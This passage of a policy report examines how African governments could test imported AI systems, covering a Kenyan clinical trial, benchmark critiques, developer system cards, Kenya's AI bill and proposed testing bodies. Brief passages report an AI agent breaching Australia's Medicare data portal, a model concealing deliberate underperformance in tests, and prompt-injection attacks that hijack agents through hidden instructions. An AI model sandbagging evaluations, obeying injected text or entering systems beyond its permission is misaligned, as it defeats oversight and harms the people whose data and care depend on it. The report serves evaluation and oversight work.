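The trial therefore rules out a large benefit but not a small one. The researchers designed it to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, so it would probably have missed a fall to 1.5%. Penda's care was also already better than average, and two weeks is a short time for measuring outcomes. Michigan Public (2026) describes a Nairobi clinical officer who credits AI Consult with helping her notice signs of a heart defect in a baby, which a specialist confirmed. If she had missed the signs, the baby might still have seemed fine two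 weeks later, and a follow-up then might not have revealed the error.

The tool did improve the officers' notes. Reviewers of 2,000 visits were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate in the AI group, which fits the earlier study. Better treatment doesn't always change whether patients recover, since many common illnesses clear up even after imperfect treatment.

Doctors reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts and considered 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. They found no serious harm caused by the tool, but the trial was too small to provide much evidence about rare harms. The researchers estimate that detecting a modest change in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

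OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice to help develop the tool, but had no say in the trial. Two of the trial's authors held stock options in Penda. Kenya's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its remit, so the study went ahead with approval from an ethics committee, two counties and the national research commission.

Other researchers can examine the finished service. Penda has published the full instructions it gives the model and offers a working demonstration copy for a $700 set-up fee and up to $500 a month. A university could test it for a year for at most $6,700, but would need Penda's agreement and could not examine the inside of GPT-4o.

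### Whose medicine does a benchmark measure?

Few services will get a trial, so most buyers will look at benchmark scores. OpenAI's HealthBench contains 5,000 health conversations, and doctors wrote criteria for grading the answers to each. According to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, 262 doctors across 60 countries contributed to the benchmark, so its design isn't narrowly American.

In the Kenyan critique, *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks* (2025), Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues object that the criteria rest on individual doctors' opinions rather than the best clinical evidence, and so may preserve regional habits and personal quirks. They also find mismatches with regional guidelines, in addition to the neglect of tropical diseases mentioned earlier. They propose tying every criterion to a named version of a clinical guideline, giving more weight to criteria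 with stronger evidence, and letting local circumstances override a general rule. For example, a benchmark might reward a chatbot for recommending a scan, but in a rural clinic with no scanner the right answer could be to refer the patient.

Adan and colleagues note that nobody ran an evaluation, so it is unknown whether a Kenyan version would lower models' scores or change which model scores highest.

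Some evidence weakens the criticism that such benchmarks rest on mere opinion, at least for HealthBench Professional, a newer one. *Position* (2026) checked the benchmark's 1,135 criteria against medical guidelines. After removing 150 that weren't about clinical matters, it found support for 881 of the other 985, or 89%, which it lowered to 86% to allow for errors. Guidelines contradicted only 28. These findings do little to answer the criticism about local fit, because a criterion can follow one country's guideline and contradict another's.

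Benchmarks can fit poorly in rich countries too. Hisada, Endo and colleagues (2025), in *Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark*, applied a translated HealthBench to two models in Japan and concluded that Japan needs its own adaptation. *MDIA* (2026) raises a different concern, that a company may have a conflict of interest when it both sells models and provides the benchmark.

African researchers have already built alternatives. Google Research describes AfriMed-QA, which draws on 60 medical schools in 16 African countries. Members of the Kenyan team worked with the Kenya Medical Association and the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention on a primary care benchmark, which they describe in *Retrieval-Augmented Clinical Benchmarking for Contextual Model Testing in Kenyan Primary Care* (2025). *Benchmarking Large Language Models and Clinicians Using Locally Generated Primary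 Healthcare Vignettes* compares five models with Kenyan clinicians on 507 written cases. A health ministry could use such material before launching a system, but test questions don't measure whether nurses will ignore the system's answers.

### Herbal medicine as a test of bias

An African benchmark can also be a poor test of safety. *Africa Health Check* (Nimo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 130 pairings of herbal remedies with countries, across ten African countries. It tested five open medical models with multiple-choice questions that offered two herbal and two Western treatments, and counted only one of the herbal treatments as correct.

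When a question described the patient and asked for a traditional plant, the models chose the correct herb 48% to 52% of the time. This is about what guessing would achieve, since the question ruled out the two Western options and left only two herbs. The models recognized that the answer should be a plant but couldn't distinguish the right herb from the wrong one. BioMistral-7B, for example, picked the right herb 49.5% of the time and the wrong one 48.7%.

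A second test measured whether three of the models rated a Western or a herbal treatment as more likely to complete a sentence. Without extra guidance, they favoured the Western one in roughly 73% to 80% of cases. Nimo and colleagues call this a cultural bias, but accept that Western answers aren't inherently wrong and that the scores don't measure harm. They also assumed that the two treatments in each pair worked equally well.

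The study relies heavily on that assumption. One entry in the dataset lists bitter leaf for fever and malaria, but a mother whose child has malaria needs a chatbot that recommends a proven drug. A more useful safety test would check whether the chatbot asks what herbs the child has taken and warns about dangerous combinations. The study does show that small medical models contain little information about African remedies, but it didn't test the leading commercial chatbots.

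### Face recognition

Organizations outside Africa can also discover problems that affect Africans. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face-recognition software from companies around the world. In December 2019 it published results for 189 algorithms, tested on about 18 million photographs of more than 8 million people. Some were immigration photographs of people from African countries, including Kenya and Nigeria.

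NIST measured false matches, in which face recognition software identifies photographs of two different people as the same person. With most algorithms, the rates were highest for West African, East African and East Asian faces and lowest for Eastern European ones. Rates often differed between countries by a factor of 100. Several algorithms from China did well on East Asian faces, which suggests that training data explains part of the gap.

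A hundredfold difference in false match rates matters most when police search a large database. Suppose the software wrongly matches one in 100,000 pairs of Eastern Europeans and one in 1,000 pairs of West Africans. If police in Warsaw compare an Eastern European suspect's photograph with those of 10,000 other people from the region, they should expect 0.1 false matches. Police in Accra who run a search of the same size on West Africans should expect ten, and could end up investigating ten innocent people.

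NIST has kept testing since then and publishes false-match rates for individual algorithms by region of birth, age and sex. Ghana's government can therefore compare products without paying for a test. This is good evidence for relying on foreign work, but it depends on three things that many AI tests lack: the tester had African data, published results by group, and named the products. Ghana would still have to check its own cameras and set its own threshold. A stricter threshold would reduce false matches, but the software would also miss more true matches.

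### How much local testing is enough?

The number of confirmed cases a local validation needs depends on how small a drop in performance it must detect. If a system catches 90 of 100 confirmed cases, its true sensitivity is probably within about six percentage points of 90%. With only a dozen cases, the margin is about 17 points, so the test could detect a complete failure but not a slight decline.

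Finding 100 cases of a disease can be expensive. If 1% of people have it, researchers have to examine about 10,000 people to find 100 cases, which is almost exactly what happened in rural South Africa. It is much cheaper to use stored X-rays from patients whose diagnosis is known, as Qin and colleagues did, and calculate the share of false alarms from the local disease rate.

Penda's studies suggest another way to test the Kenyan health ministry's chatbot. During the rollout of AI Consult, Penda ran the software in "shadow mode" for officers in the comparison group, recording its advice without showing it to them. The ministry could do something similar on a telephone or text-message line. Nurses would answer parents' questions as usual while the chatbot drafted replies that nobody sent, and clinicians would later compare the two sets of replies.

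The test should include at least 100 messages about children with danger signs, because a random sample might contain only a few. If the chatbot told 98 of those 100 families to go to a clinic and the nurses told 90, the ministry would have a good reason to launch the chatbot. If the chatbot told only 80, the ministry would learn of the problem without putting a child at risk.

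## What do developers' own tests cover?

Before a ministry tests an imported model, it can read the developer's own results. A company that releases a major model usually publishes a system card (Google calls it a "model card"), which reports on the model's abilities and safety tests. In the card for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, the sections on health care and multilingual performance take up four of more than 200 pages. Recent cards show how well models understand a few African languages but contain very little about how safely the models behave in those languages.

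### Which languages the cards name

The table below compares Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), and a 2025 *Nature* paper on R1, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that Africans used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people elsewhere.

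| Model | Date of document | Languages in safety tests | Languages in ability tests | Tests set in Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin, Russian | 42, including Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa | None among the harmful-request or language tests |
| GPT-6 Astra (overview) | September 2026 | None named | None named | None named |
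| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | Several, combined into one result | 14, including Swahili and Yoruba | None reported |
| DeepSeek R1 | September 2025 | 50 | Mainly English and Chinese | None reported |

Anthropic and Google have since released Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4, so the table describes their slightly older models.

Hundreds of millions of Africans use Arabic, English or French, so Anthropic's safety results are more useful to a ministry in Cairo or Dakar than to one in Nairobi. But many patients in Cairo and Dakar would write in Egyptian Arabic or Wolof.

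Anthropic also combines the results for its seven languages into a single figure. Without extra instructions, Fable 5.1 gave a harmful answer to about 5.3% of harmful prompts. If each language had the same number of prompts, that average could come from a rate of about 5% in all seven, or from 1% in six and 31% in the seventh.

OpenAI's overview summarises a longer card, so it doesn't prove that the company tested only in English. But OpenAI does market the model in Swahili. Its launch page for Kenya, *GPT-6 Astra*, presents the model as the world's most intelligent and most "aligned", meaning the one that best does what people intend. The Swahili word used for "aligned", *unaolingana*, ordinarily means "matching", so many Kenyan readers would probably miss the safety claim.

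A developer's claim that a model supports many languages also doesn't show that the model is equally safe in all of them. Google DeepMind advertises support for over 140 languages on its *Gemma 4 31B* page, but in AfriGuard's independent test the model scored 19 points lower on safety in African languages than in English.

### Ability scores and safety scores

An ability score measures how often a model gets a task right, while a safety score measures how it handles requests that could lead to harm. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page publishes ability scores for the company's newest models. The scores come from Global-MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, translated into 42 languages. Each is given as a percentage of the same model's English score.

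| Model | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.2% | 98.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98.3% | 96.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.9% | 93.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 94.0% | 87.0% |

Reporting scores relative to English makes the gaps look smaller than they are. The page doesn't include the English scores, but if Haiku 5.5, the cheapest of the four models, answered 90% of the English questions correctly, it would have got about 78% right in Yoruba. Its error rate would have risen from 10% to 22%. With the same English score, a model with no ability in Yoruba could still score about 28% on this scale by guessing among the four options.

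None of these figures measures how a model responds to harmful requests, such as how to poison a neighbour. The earlier small model Claude Haiku 4.5 gave harmful answers to 58% of TukaBench's standard prompts in Yoruba. It must have understood many of them, so its safety training lagged behind its ability in Yoruba.

Ability scores still help to show whether a model gives few harmful answers only because it understands the language poorly. Fable 5.2's high score in Yoruba makes that unlikely, so a safety test in Yoruba would be easier to interpret for this model than for most older ones. Anthropic advises customers to test the model in any language they plan to use.

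### OpenAI's work on five African languages

For its 2024 GPT-4o system card, OpenAI worked with outside researchers and language facilitators to build evaluations in Amharic, Hausa, Northern Sotho, Swahili and Yoruba. The evaluations belong to the same project as Masakhane's Uhura, which includes translated questions on school science and common falsehoods, and they add a new reading test.

In one set of OpenAI results, based on about 500 questions per language, some models performed poorly in African languages. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 80.3% in English, 62.1% in Swahili and 6.1% in Amharic. Guessing would have produced about 25%, so the model must often have failed to give a usable answer in Amharic. GPT-4o mini scored 93.9% in English but only 58.5% in Hausa and 37.4% in Northern Sotho. GPT-4o narrowed the gaps. OpenAI shared the test data so that others could use it.

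These three tests measured knowledge, reading and truthfulness. The truthfulness test, which covers common falsehoods, is the most relevant to safety because a chatbot that repeats a myth about vaccines could do harm. But none of the tests measured whether models refuse dangerous requests.

OpenAI continued only part of this work. Its system cards for o1 (December 2024) and GPT-5 (August 2025) included Swahili and Yoruba scores on a translated general-knowledge test, but no scores for Amharic, Hausa or Northern Sotho. The 2026 overview of GPT-6 Astra mentions no African language.

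### The tested version and the purchased one

Developers often report their best safety results for their own apps, but a company building a chatbot for a ministry would normally use the model through its API. Anthropic publishes safety figures for both its apps and its API.

| Claude Fable 5.1 | Through the API, without added instructions | On Anthropic's own website |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to single harmful requests | 5.33% | 0.47% |
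| Refusals of harmless requests on sensitive subjects | 0% | 0.34% |
| Appropriate behaviour throughout child-safety conversations | 84% | 100% |

Harmful answers were about eleven times as common through the API as on Anthropic's website. Anthropic attributes most of the improvement on its website to the standing instructions it gives the model there, which also helped in conversations about suicide and self-harm. A Kenyan supplier using the API would have to write its own instructions. Anthropic graded strictly and left out some of the safeguards it uses in practice, so the real rates may be lower in both settings.

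DeepSeek's paper describes a Chinese and English safety test that its testers translated into 50 languages. R1 scored about 86% with DeepSeek's own filter and about 74% without it. Anyone who downloads the open-weight model gets it without the filter.

A buyer may not get the same model for every question. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, the company's safeguards send many queries about biology or cybersecurity to less capable models. A question about a child's fever probably wouldn't trigger the safeguards, but a nurse's question about a dangerous pathogen might. The ministry should ask which model would answer such questions and test that one too.

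### What developers and outsiders publish

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 sources published after release, mostly by outsiders. It covered seven topics: bias, sensitive content, differences in performance between groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. A report got 0 for a topic it left out, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for results with little explanation and 3 for detailed results.

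Developers' reports scored 0.77 on average, and outside evaluations scored 2.64. Part of this gap arises because Reuel and colleagues scored each developer's report on all seven topics but searched for outside studies topic by topic. A study with a perfect score on bias and zero on the other six topics would average only 0.43, so the 2.64 must mainly reflect scores on the topics that each study set out to cover.

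The scores for individual developers are more informative. Results by language would most naturally fall under differences in performance between groups.

| Developer | Average for all seven topics | Differences in performance between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.30 | 1.33 |
| Meta | 1.18 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| OpenAI | 0.74 | 1.18 |
| Anthropic | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Mistral | 0.32 | 1.36 |
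| Z.ai | 0.29 | 0 |

DeepSeek published about as much detail overall as OpenAI and more than Anthropic, so a buyer can't assume that Chinese developers disclose less. But Z.ai, also Chinese, published much less than any of the three. The scores measure only how much detail a company published, so a bad test with a thorough description could score 3. The scores also predate the 2026 cards.

Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models. One said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". That would explain why few developers test safety in Hausa or Swahili, since few buyers or regulators demand it. The same interviewee said the company downplays bias in the current political climate.

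Outside researchers don't fill all the gaps. They study popular American models most, followed by Chinese ones, so a small model made for African farmers might get no outside scrutiny. Some facts can come only from the developer, such as how it treats the people who label its data. Only about 15 of the 186 reports covered the treatment of these workers, even though some of them are in Kenya.

### Reasons to trust developers, and reasons for doubt

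Developers have better access to their models than anyone else. Anthropic can examine Fable 5.1's internal workings, test versions without safety training and watch how the model behaves in the company's own projects. Anthropic also has skilled staff and a reputation to protect.

Developers do publish results that make them look bad. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, when acting as an agent, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. OpenAI admits that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor and can sometimes hide deliberate underperformance in a test when told to do so. The change log of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also notes that an absence of failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability in other settings, which would include a Kenyan clinic.

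The main reason to doubt developers' own tests is that the company being judged chooses the questions. Anthropic's figures imply that Claude Sonnet 5 gave harmful answers to 3.3% of harmful requests through the API, across seven languages. Independent researchers tested the same model on TukaBench and found rates of 9.4% in English and 10.8% in African languages. Both results may be correct, because the prompts and the grading differed. But a ministry that read only Anthropic's figures would expect about a third as many harmful answers as one that read only TukaBench's.

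Developers also often use their own models as graders. Claude Opus 4.8 graded Fable 5.1's answers on HealthBench, and another Claude model simulated the user in Anthropic's longer safety conversations. This makes large tests affordable, but a grader from the same family may miss the same errors as the tested model, and a simulated user may not write like a worried parent in Kisumu.

Anthropic's choice of test subjects also reflects where it works. A page of model summaries by Anthropic (2026) describes a test of political fairness with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, and its example contrasts Democratic and Republican views of health policy. Anthropic also tested Claude Haiku 5.5 on 300 harmful requests about elections, and the model responded safely to all of them. Officials in Kenya, which votes in August 2027, would also want to know how the model handles ethnic incitement in Swahili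 or Kikuyu.

Developers also decide when to publish their test results. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, although it had promised at a summit in Seoul to disclose its models' abilities and limitations. On 2 April, the company told Fortune (2025) that it had tested the model and that a card was "forthcoming". It still hadn't published one a week later, but did so later that month. A ministry that adopted the model at release would have used it for weeks without any published safety results.

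Outside testers reduce these problems, but they mostly test for other dangers. Anthropic ran most of the tests on Fable 5.1 itself. It hired Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs to attack the model's cybersecurity safeguards, and each company sent more than 6,500 requests. METR, an independent evaluator, studied how far the model could speed up AI research. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes the next card, which again includes work by METR and the UK's institute. He also disputes Anthropic's decision that the model hadn't crossed one of its risk thresholds. Anthropic made this criticism possible by publishing the evidence, but the criticism is of little help to a clinic because it concerns the automation of AI research.

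Some outside test results do apply to African deployments. A security company worked with the British and American government institutes to test whether instructions hidden in a document or web page can hijack an agent. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 83.2% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.1% of the time against Haiku 5.5. If the ministry's chatbot reads outside documents, this result is a good reason to insist on the newer model, though the attacks might work better in Swahili.

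### The Medicare breach in Australia

A government that relies on developers for test results may also have to rely on them to report accidents. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government didn't learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

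Australian officials didn't know about the incident for about three months, so they couldn't check the portal for damage, warn patients or look for similar weaknesses elsewhere. A system card wouldn't have solved this, because it reports tests on one model around the time of its release, and governments need to hear about incidents when they happen.

Australia is a rich American ally and belongs to the international testing network. A country with a smaller market and less diplomatic influence could expect to wait as long or longer, and might never hear of a minor breach. Developers also have stronger reasons to satisfy the governments that regulate them. Anthropic's card lists California's AI transparency law and the European Union's code of practice as rules its compliance framework covers, but no African law.

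Kenya's Data Protection Act requires an organisation that controls personal data to report a serious breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. This deadline does little if the hospital hasn't noticed the breach and the developer doesn't disclose it. The health ministry could write a similar deadline into its chatbot contract, but the contract would cover only that service. It wouldn't oblige a developer to report that an agent working for somebody else had entered a Kenyan hospital's database.

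### What a developer would need to disclose

An importing country could judge a developer's test without repeating it if the developer published enough detail. The last column shows how far Anthropic's test of single harmful requests to Fable 5.1 meets each need.

| Information | What it would tell the Kenyan ministry | Published for Fable 5.1? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model, instructions and filters | Whether the result applies to the chatbot on offer | Largely, for the API and Anthropic's website |
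| Refusals, harmful answers and irrelevant replies in each language | Whether safety is worse in Swahili, and whether the model understood the prompts | No, only combined rates |
| Who wrote and translated the prompts, with a sample | Whether they resemble what Kenyans would ask | No, only the general subjects and an example |
| Agreement between AI judges and native speakers in each language | How far to trust the scores | No |

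The ministry would also need prompt notice of changes to the model and of serious incidents, because either could make an old result worthless.

Much of this would cost developers almost nothing. Anthropic already has the results for each of its seven languages and could publish them separately. Adding Swahili would cost only about $7,600 at the wages and prices assumed earlier, including translating 699 prompts, paying two people to grade one model's answers, and model fees.

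Developers have a good reason to keep most prompts private, since other companies might train on them, but a sample would be enough for a spot check. If a developer reported harmful answers to 2% of its Swahili prompts and released 60 of those prompts, chosen at random, the ministry should expect about one harmful answer when it runs them. If the developer's figure were right for the chatbot, the chance of finding six or more would be less than one in 500. Two Swahili speakers could grade the answers in three hours each.

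## Who would do the testing, and with what legal power?

Finding a dangerous fault in a chatbot does not by itself keep the chatbot out of clinics. Someone also needs the legal power to demand access to the system before it is sold, or to stop its use afterwards. No African state appears to have a law in force that requires a general-purpose chatbot to pass a safety test before launch. Laws on personal data, medical devices and public purchasing cover parts of the problem, and Kenya's health ministry could already use the purchasing laws.

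### What existing laws allow

Data protection laws are the most common. About 45 African countries have one, and 39 have a working authority to enforce it, up from fewer than ten in 2015, according to the news site iAfrica. But Kinfe Yilma and Grace Mutung'u, who study technology law, write in an analysis republished by allAfrica (2026) that many countries either have no authority yet or have one that lacks the resources to enforce the law. If iAfrica's figures are right, only about six countries with a law have no working authority, so the lack of resources is probably the bigger problem.

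Kenya's Data Protection Act requires organisations to assess the risks before they use personal data in ways that could seriously threaten people's rights. In May 2025 the High Court enforced this duty against Worldcoin, a foreign project that had offered Kenyans cryptocurrency for scans of their irises, and ordered it to delete the scans. Worldcoin hadn't done an adequate assessment, and the judge didn't accept consent given in return for payment.

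The same duty would probably apply to the ministry's chatbot, since parents would send it sensitive details about their children. But the ministry or its supplier would write the assessment. It would mainly cover how the chatbot uses data, and a chatbot that handles data lawfully could still recommend a lethal dose.

Medical device laws come closer to requiring a safety test. In South Africa, a company needs a licence from the health products regulator, SAHPRA, to import software that counts as a medical device. Kenya also regulates devices, but its regulator decided that Penda Health's AI Consult fell outside its authority, even though the tool comments on diagnoses and prescriptions. A chatbot that only offers parents general advice would be even less likely to count as a device. If Kenyan law allows a broader reading of "device", the regulator could adopt one much faster than parliament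 could pass an AI law.

Since 2005 the Kenya Bureau of Standards has appointed inspection companies to check many physical imports in the exporting country against the standards that apply in Kenya. Traders pay the companies' fees, and importers need a certificate of conformity. An AI service used over the internet doesn't pass through customs, so this scheme can't stop it. But the ministry could copy the idea without Kenya having to own the computers needed for testing. It would write the test itself, let any approved laboratory run it, and charge the supplier.

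### Kenya's stalled AI bill

Kenya came close to debating a much stronger law. Senator Karen Nyamu's Artificial Intelligence Bill would have created an AI Commissioner with power to inspect systems and records, demand information from providers, summon witnesses and issue enforcement notices, according to the Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest* (2026). The Commissioner would also have had access to training data (TechCabal's *Kenya’s AI bill creates a new digital sheriff with sweeping powers*, 2026). The rules would have applied to any business operating AI systems in Kenya, including multinational and cross-border businesses (Afriwise's *Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026*).

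The bill's explanatory memorandum describes it as a response to gaps in existing laws (EY, 2026). The bill would have filled some of those gaps for the health chatbot. It listed health care as a high-risk use, so the supplier and the ministry would have had to assess the chatbot's risks and its effects on human rights before launch. The Commissioner would have reviewed their assessment because the chatbot was for a public service.

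But the bill left the form of the assessments to later regulations, which could have required local validation, such as a test in Kiswahili or on Kenyan patients, or accepted a document written in California.

The fines were also small for a large company. Launching a high-risk system without the required assessment could have brought a fine of up to KSh 5 million (about $38,500), or up to two years in prison for the people responsible. Obstructing the Commissioner, for example by failing to submit a required report, could have brought a fine of up to KSh 1 million (about $7,700). That is roughly what a developer would pay to add Swahili to its own safety test, by the estimate in the previous section. The threat of prison might have worried a foreign company's managers in Nairobi more than the fines.

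In October 2026 the Senate's technology committee rejected the bill because it thought the fines, criminal liability and compliance duties would discourage local developers. Ngugi (2026), in *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*, considers this a fair concern, since many Kenyan AI companies are start-ups with thin margins. He also mentions fines based on turnover, which the parliamentary digest doesn't list. Such fines would address much of the committee's objection, because a fixed fine that is trivial for OpenAI could close a start-up.

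A Kenyan Senate committee recommended that the Senate not proceed with the AI bill and that AI legislation wait for a national policy, Whitehead (2026) reported on 4 December in *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*. The bill had its first reading in April, and Mzalendo's tracking page, *The Artificial Intelligence Bill*, records no vote by the full Senate. The bill is therefore still formally pending, but it is unlikely to pass soon.

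Kenyans can also go to court. According to iAfrica, the High Court issued an order on 6 February 2026 in response to a petition arguing that the lack of safeguards for high-risk AI threatens privacy and equality. A court can push a government to act, but another body would have to do the testing.

### Draft laws in Ethiopia, Morocco and elsewhere

Ethiopia's draft law would ban some uses of AI, set criminal penalties and define the regulatory powers of the Ethiopian AI Institute. *Strategy as Governance* (Yilma and Wodajo, 2025) reports that, under a 2022 regulation, the institute develops and sells AI products, drafts AI laws and regulates private companies' AI research. If it sold a translation system to hospitals and then had to judge a foreign competitor's system, neither the competitor nor the hospitals could be confident of a fair result.

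The draft doesn't seem to have become law. In July 2026 Ethiopia still had no dedicated framework for AI in criminal proceedings, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Ethiopia's Emerging AI in Criminal Justice* (2026). It relied on a national AI policy and general laws on data and computer crime. In September the Council of Ministers approved measures to strengthen data governance, among other things (allAfrica, *Ethiopia*, 2026), but better data rules wouldn't by themselves oblige a company to let anyone test its model.

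Morocco has drafted a law called "Digital X.0", which covers AI, data and digital identity. The government's General Secretariat was reviewing the draft in November 2025 (Njoya, 2025, *Morocco Drafts Landmark Law to Govern AI, Data, and Digital Identity*), and parliament doesn't appear to have adopted it since. Yilma and Wodajo say that Morocco's proposed legislation would also create a regulatory agency.

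Other countries are at a similar stage:

- **Nigeria.** Legislators have introduced several AI bills since 2021 (IAPP's *Nigeria moves toward comprehensive AI regulation*), but the country still had no dedicated AI law in August 2026. It relied on general laws and rules for particular sectors, as Buza and Taha (2026), in *Nigeria's AI Governance Approach*, explain.
- **Angola.** A proposed law would cover the development, supply and use of AI and sort systems by risk (Tech Hive Advisory's *Review of Angola's Proposed Law on Artificial Intelligence*).
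- **South Africa.** In April 2026 the government published a draft AI policy for comment and called it a "work-in-progress" (UCT Libraries' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026)). A policy wouldn't give testers legal powers in any case.

In one index, only 4.68% of the indicators assessed for Africa were backed by fully binding law, and nearly 79.5% had no specific regulation, according to Le360's *Africa’s AI ambitions outpace regulation, new global index warns*. These are shares of indicators, not of countries.

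The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Commission had gained the power to evaluate general-purpose AI models and restrict their access to the market. Since 2 August, the Commission has also been able to fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer therefore risks losing money and customers if it refuses the Commission, but usually not if it refuses a Kenyan tester.

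African governments could copy these powers, but Yilma and Mutung'u warn against importing European rules wholesale. The Kenyan and Ethiopian bills both follow the EU in sorting AI systems by risk, an approach designed for countries with well-funded regulators. A Kenyan official with no technical staff could do little with a 200-page risk assessment. This is a good argument for a short law that gives a competent body the right to test a few important kinds of system. It is a weaker argument for having no law, since even skilled testers need access to the systems.

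### Four possible testing bodies

Governments and researchers have suggested four main kinds of body. Two of them exist in some form.

| | Kenya's institute | A regional institute | Eswatini's centre | A BRICS mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | A small team at work | Proposed | Launched October 2026, laboratory only proposed | Proposed September 2026 |
| Mandate | Joint tests, with no founding law | Testing and advice for many states | Training, standards and later testing | Independent scientific evaluation |
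| Funding | No published budget | None announced | None announced | None announced |
| Computing power | None known | None | None announced | None of its own, but large members have plenty |
| Access to models | Through joint tests | Would have to negotiate | Would have to negotiate | Probably better for Chinese models than American ones |
| Independence | Part of the government | Depends on its host and funders | Tied to a partner that also builds AI | Depends on governments that support AI developers |

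Kenya's national team has no clear legal status, but unlike the other three, it has experience of joint testing. Orembo also mentions a regulatory sandbox at Kenya's Communications Authority, where companies can try out new AI applications under supervision. A regulator can set testing conditions for companies that want to enter a sandbox, but the sandbox gives it little power over those that stay out.

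Turning the team into a statutory body wouldn't automatically make it independent. Under the stalled bill, the president could have removed the Commissioner on a minister's recommendation, for reasons that included incompetence. Staff would have had to keep everything they learned confidential unless the law authorised them to disclose it. A future law could fix this by giving testers an explicit right to publish their results and requiring a court or tribunal to approve the removal of their director.

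Orembo wants an AI safety institute that would operate through the African Union (AU) and build on the AU's Continental AI Strategy of July 2024. That strategy is a weak legal foundation. Yilma and Wodajo argue that the AU adopted it mainly to influence negotiations at the United Nations. Moussa Faki Mahamat, then chair of the AU Commission, told ministers that the strategy and a related document would serve as "advocacy instruments". Member states would have to decide separately to fund a testing institute, and pass national laws if they wanted companies to obey it.

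The Africa AI Council, which governments endorsed at a summit in Kigali in April 2025, is the other body that could host the testing. A month after the summit, its agenda was still undefined, and Wiaterek and colleagues expected it to avoid regulation-heavy positions. They suggest that the Council start with a temporary group of African experts, which it could convene immediately. A permanent task force would follow, to check whether AI models in use meet the Council's safety standards. The task force could work with existing groups such as the ILINA Program and the Wits MIND Institute. Over time, national teams would take over most of the testing, and the task force would become a forum for sharing methods.

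Eswatini's standards authority, ESWASA, launched its AI Safety and Standards Centre of Excellence with AICE Africa on 27 October 2026. Omelo lists less dependence on external assessments among the centre's aims. The centre will first modernise ESWASA's own operations, using an AI platform called EswasaOne that its partners are building, and will later offer training and services to industry. The laboratory that would test AI systems in African languages and conditions is only "proposed", and certification depends on having validated methods, qualified staff and accreditation, according to a Capital FM report republished by allAfrica (2026).

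Those conditions are sensible, but the standards the centre plans to draw on are a reason for caution. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, and ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing AI risks. A company could have excellent procedures and still sell a chatbot that misunderstands Zulu, so the centre would also need test questions, graders and a pass mark. It should let someone else evaluate EswasaOne, because AICE Africa can't independently judge a platform it helped build.

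South African President Cyril Ramaphosa proposed that BRICS create an international mechanism for the independent scientific evaluation of AI (Whitehead, 2026, *Ramaphosa Proposes BRICS Mechanism for Independent Scientific Evaluation of AI*). BRICS is a group of large emerging economies that includes China, India, Russia and Brazil. South Africa, Egypt and Ethiopia are also members, but Kenya is not.

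China and India could supply far more computing power and technical staff than any African state. But American developers would probably be reluctant to give confidential access to a testing body in which China and Russia had influence. The body could start with Chinese open-weight models, though those would be the hardest test of its independence, because a bad result would embarrass China, one of its most powerful members.

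### Should African states pool their testing?

A shared body would save money and spare each country from hiring the same scarce specialists. By the earlier estimates, a year of Kiswahili testing would cost about $102,000, including two permanent staff. If Kenya, Tanzania, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo each ran their own tests, they would spend about $408,000 in total. Sharing one test would cost them about $25,500 each. Nigeria and Niger could also save by sharing tests in Hausa, as could Malawi and Zambia in Chichewa. Each country would still have to check how the system worked in its own clinics.

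Joint action would also give small states more bargaining power. A developer might decline to arrange special testing for Eswatini, which has just over a million people, but would find it harder to refuse a large group of countries that planned to buy together. African states did something similar during the COVID-19 pandemic. They formed a team to buy vaccines in November 2020, and by the end of March 2021 it had agreed a deal with Johnson & Johnson for 220 million doses.

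Continental institutions usually work more slowly. In 2019 African ministers asked member states to set up a working group on AI. The group first met in February 2021, and the AU adopted its AI strategy in July 2024. The AU's convention on cybersecurity and data protection took nine years to come into force, and the African Medicines Agency also took years to set up, while a chatbot might go through a dozen versions in that time.

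Different national laws would further weaken a shared body. Suppose a regional institute found that a medical chatbot gave dangerous advice. South Africa's SAHPRA might be able to act if the chatbot counted as a medical device, and Kenya's ministry could cancel its contract, but a country with neither a relevant law nor a contract could only warn the public.

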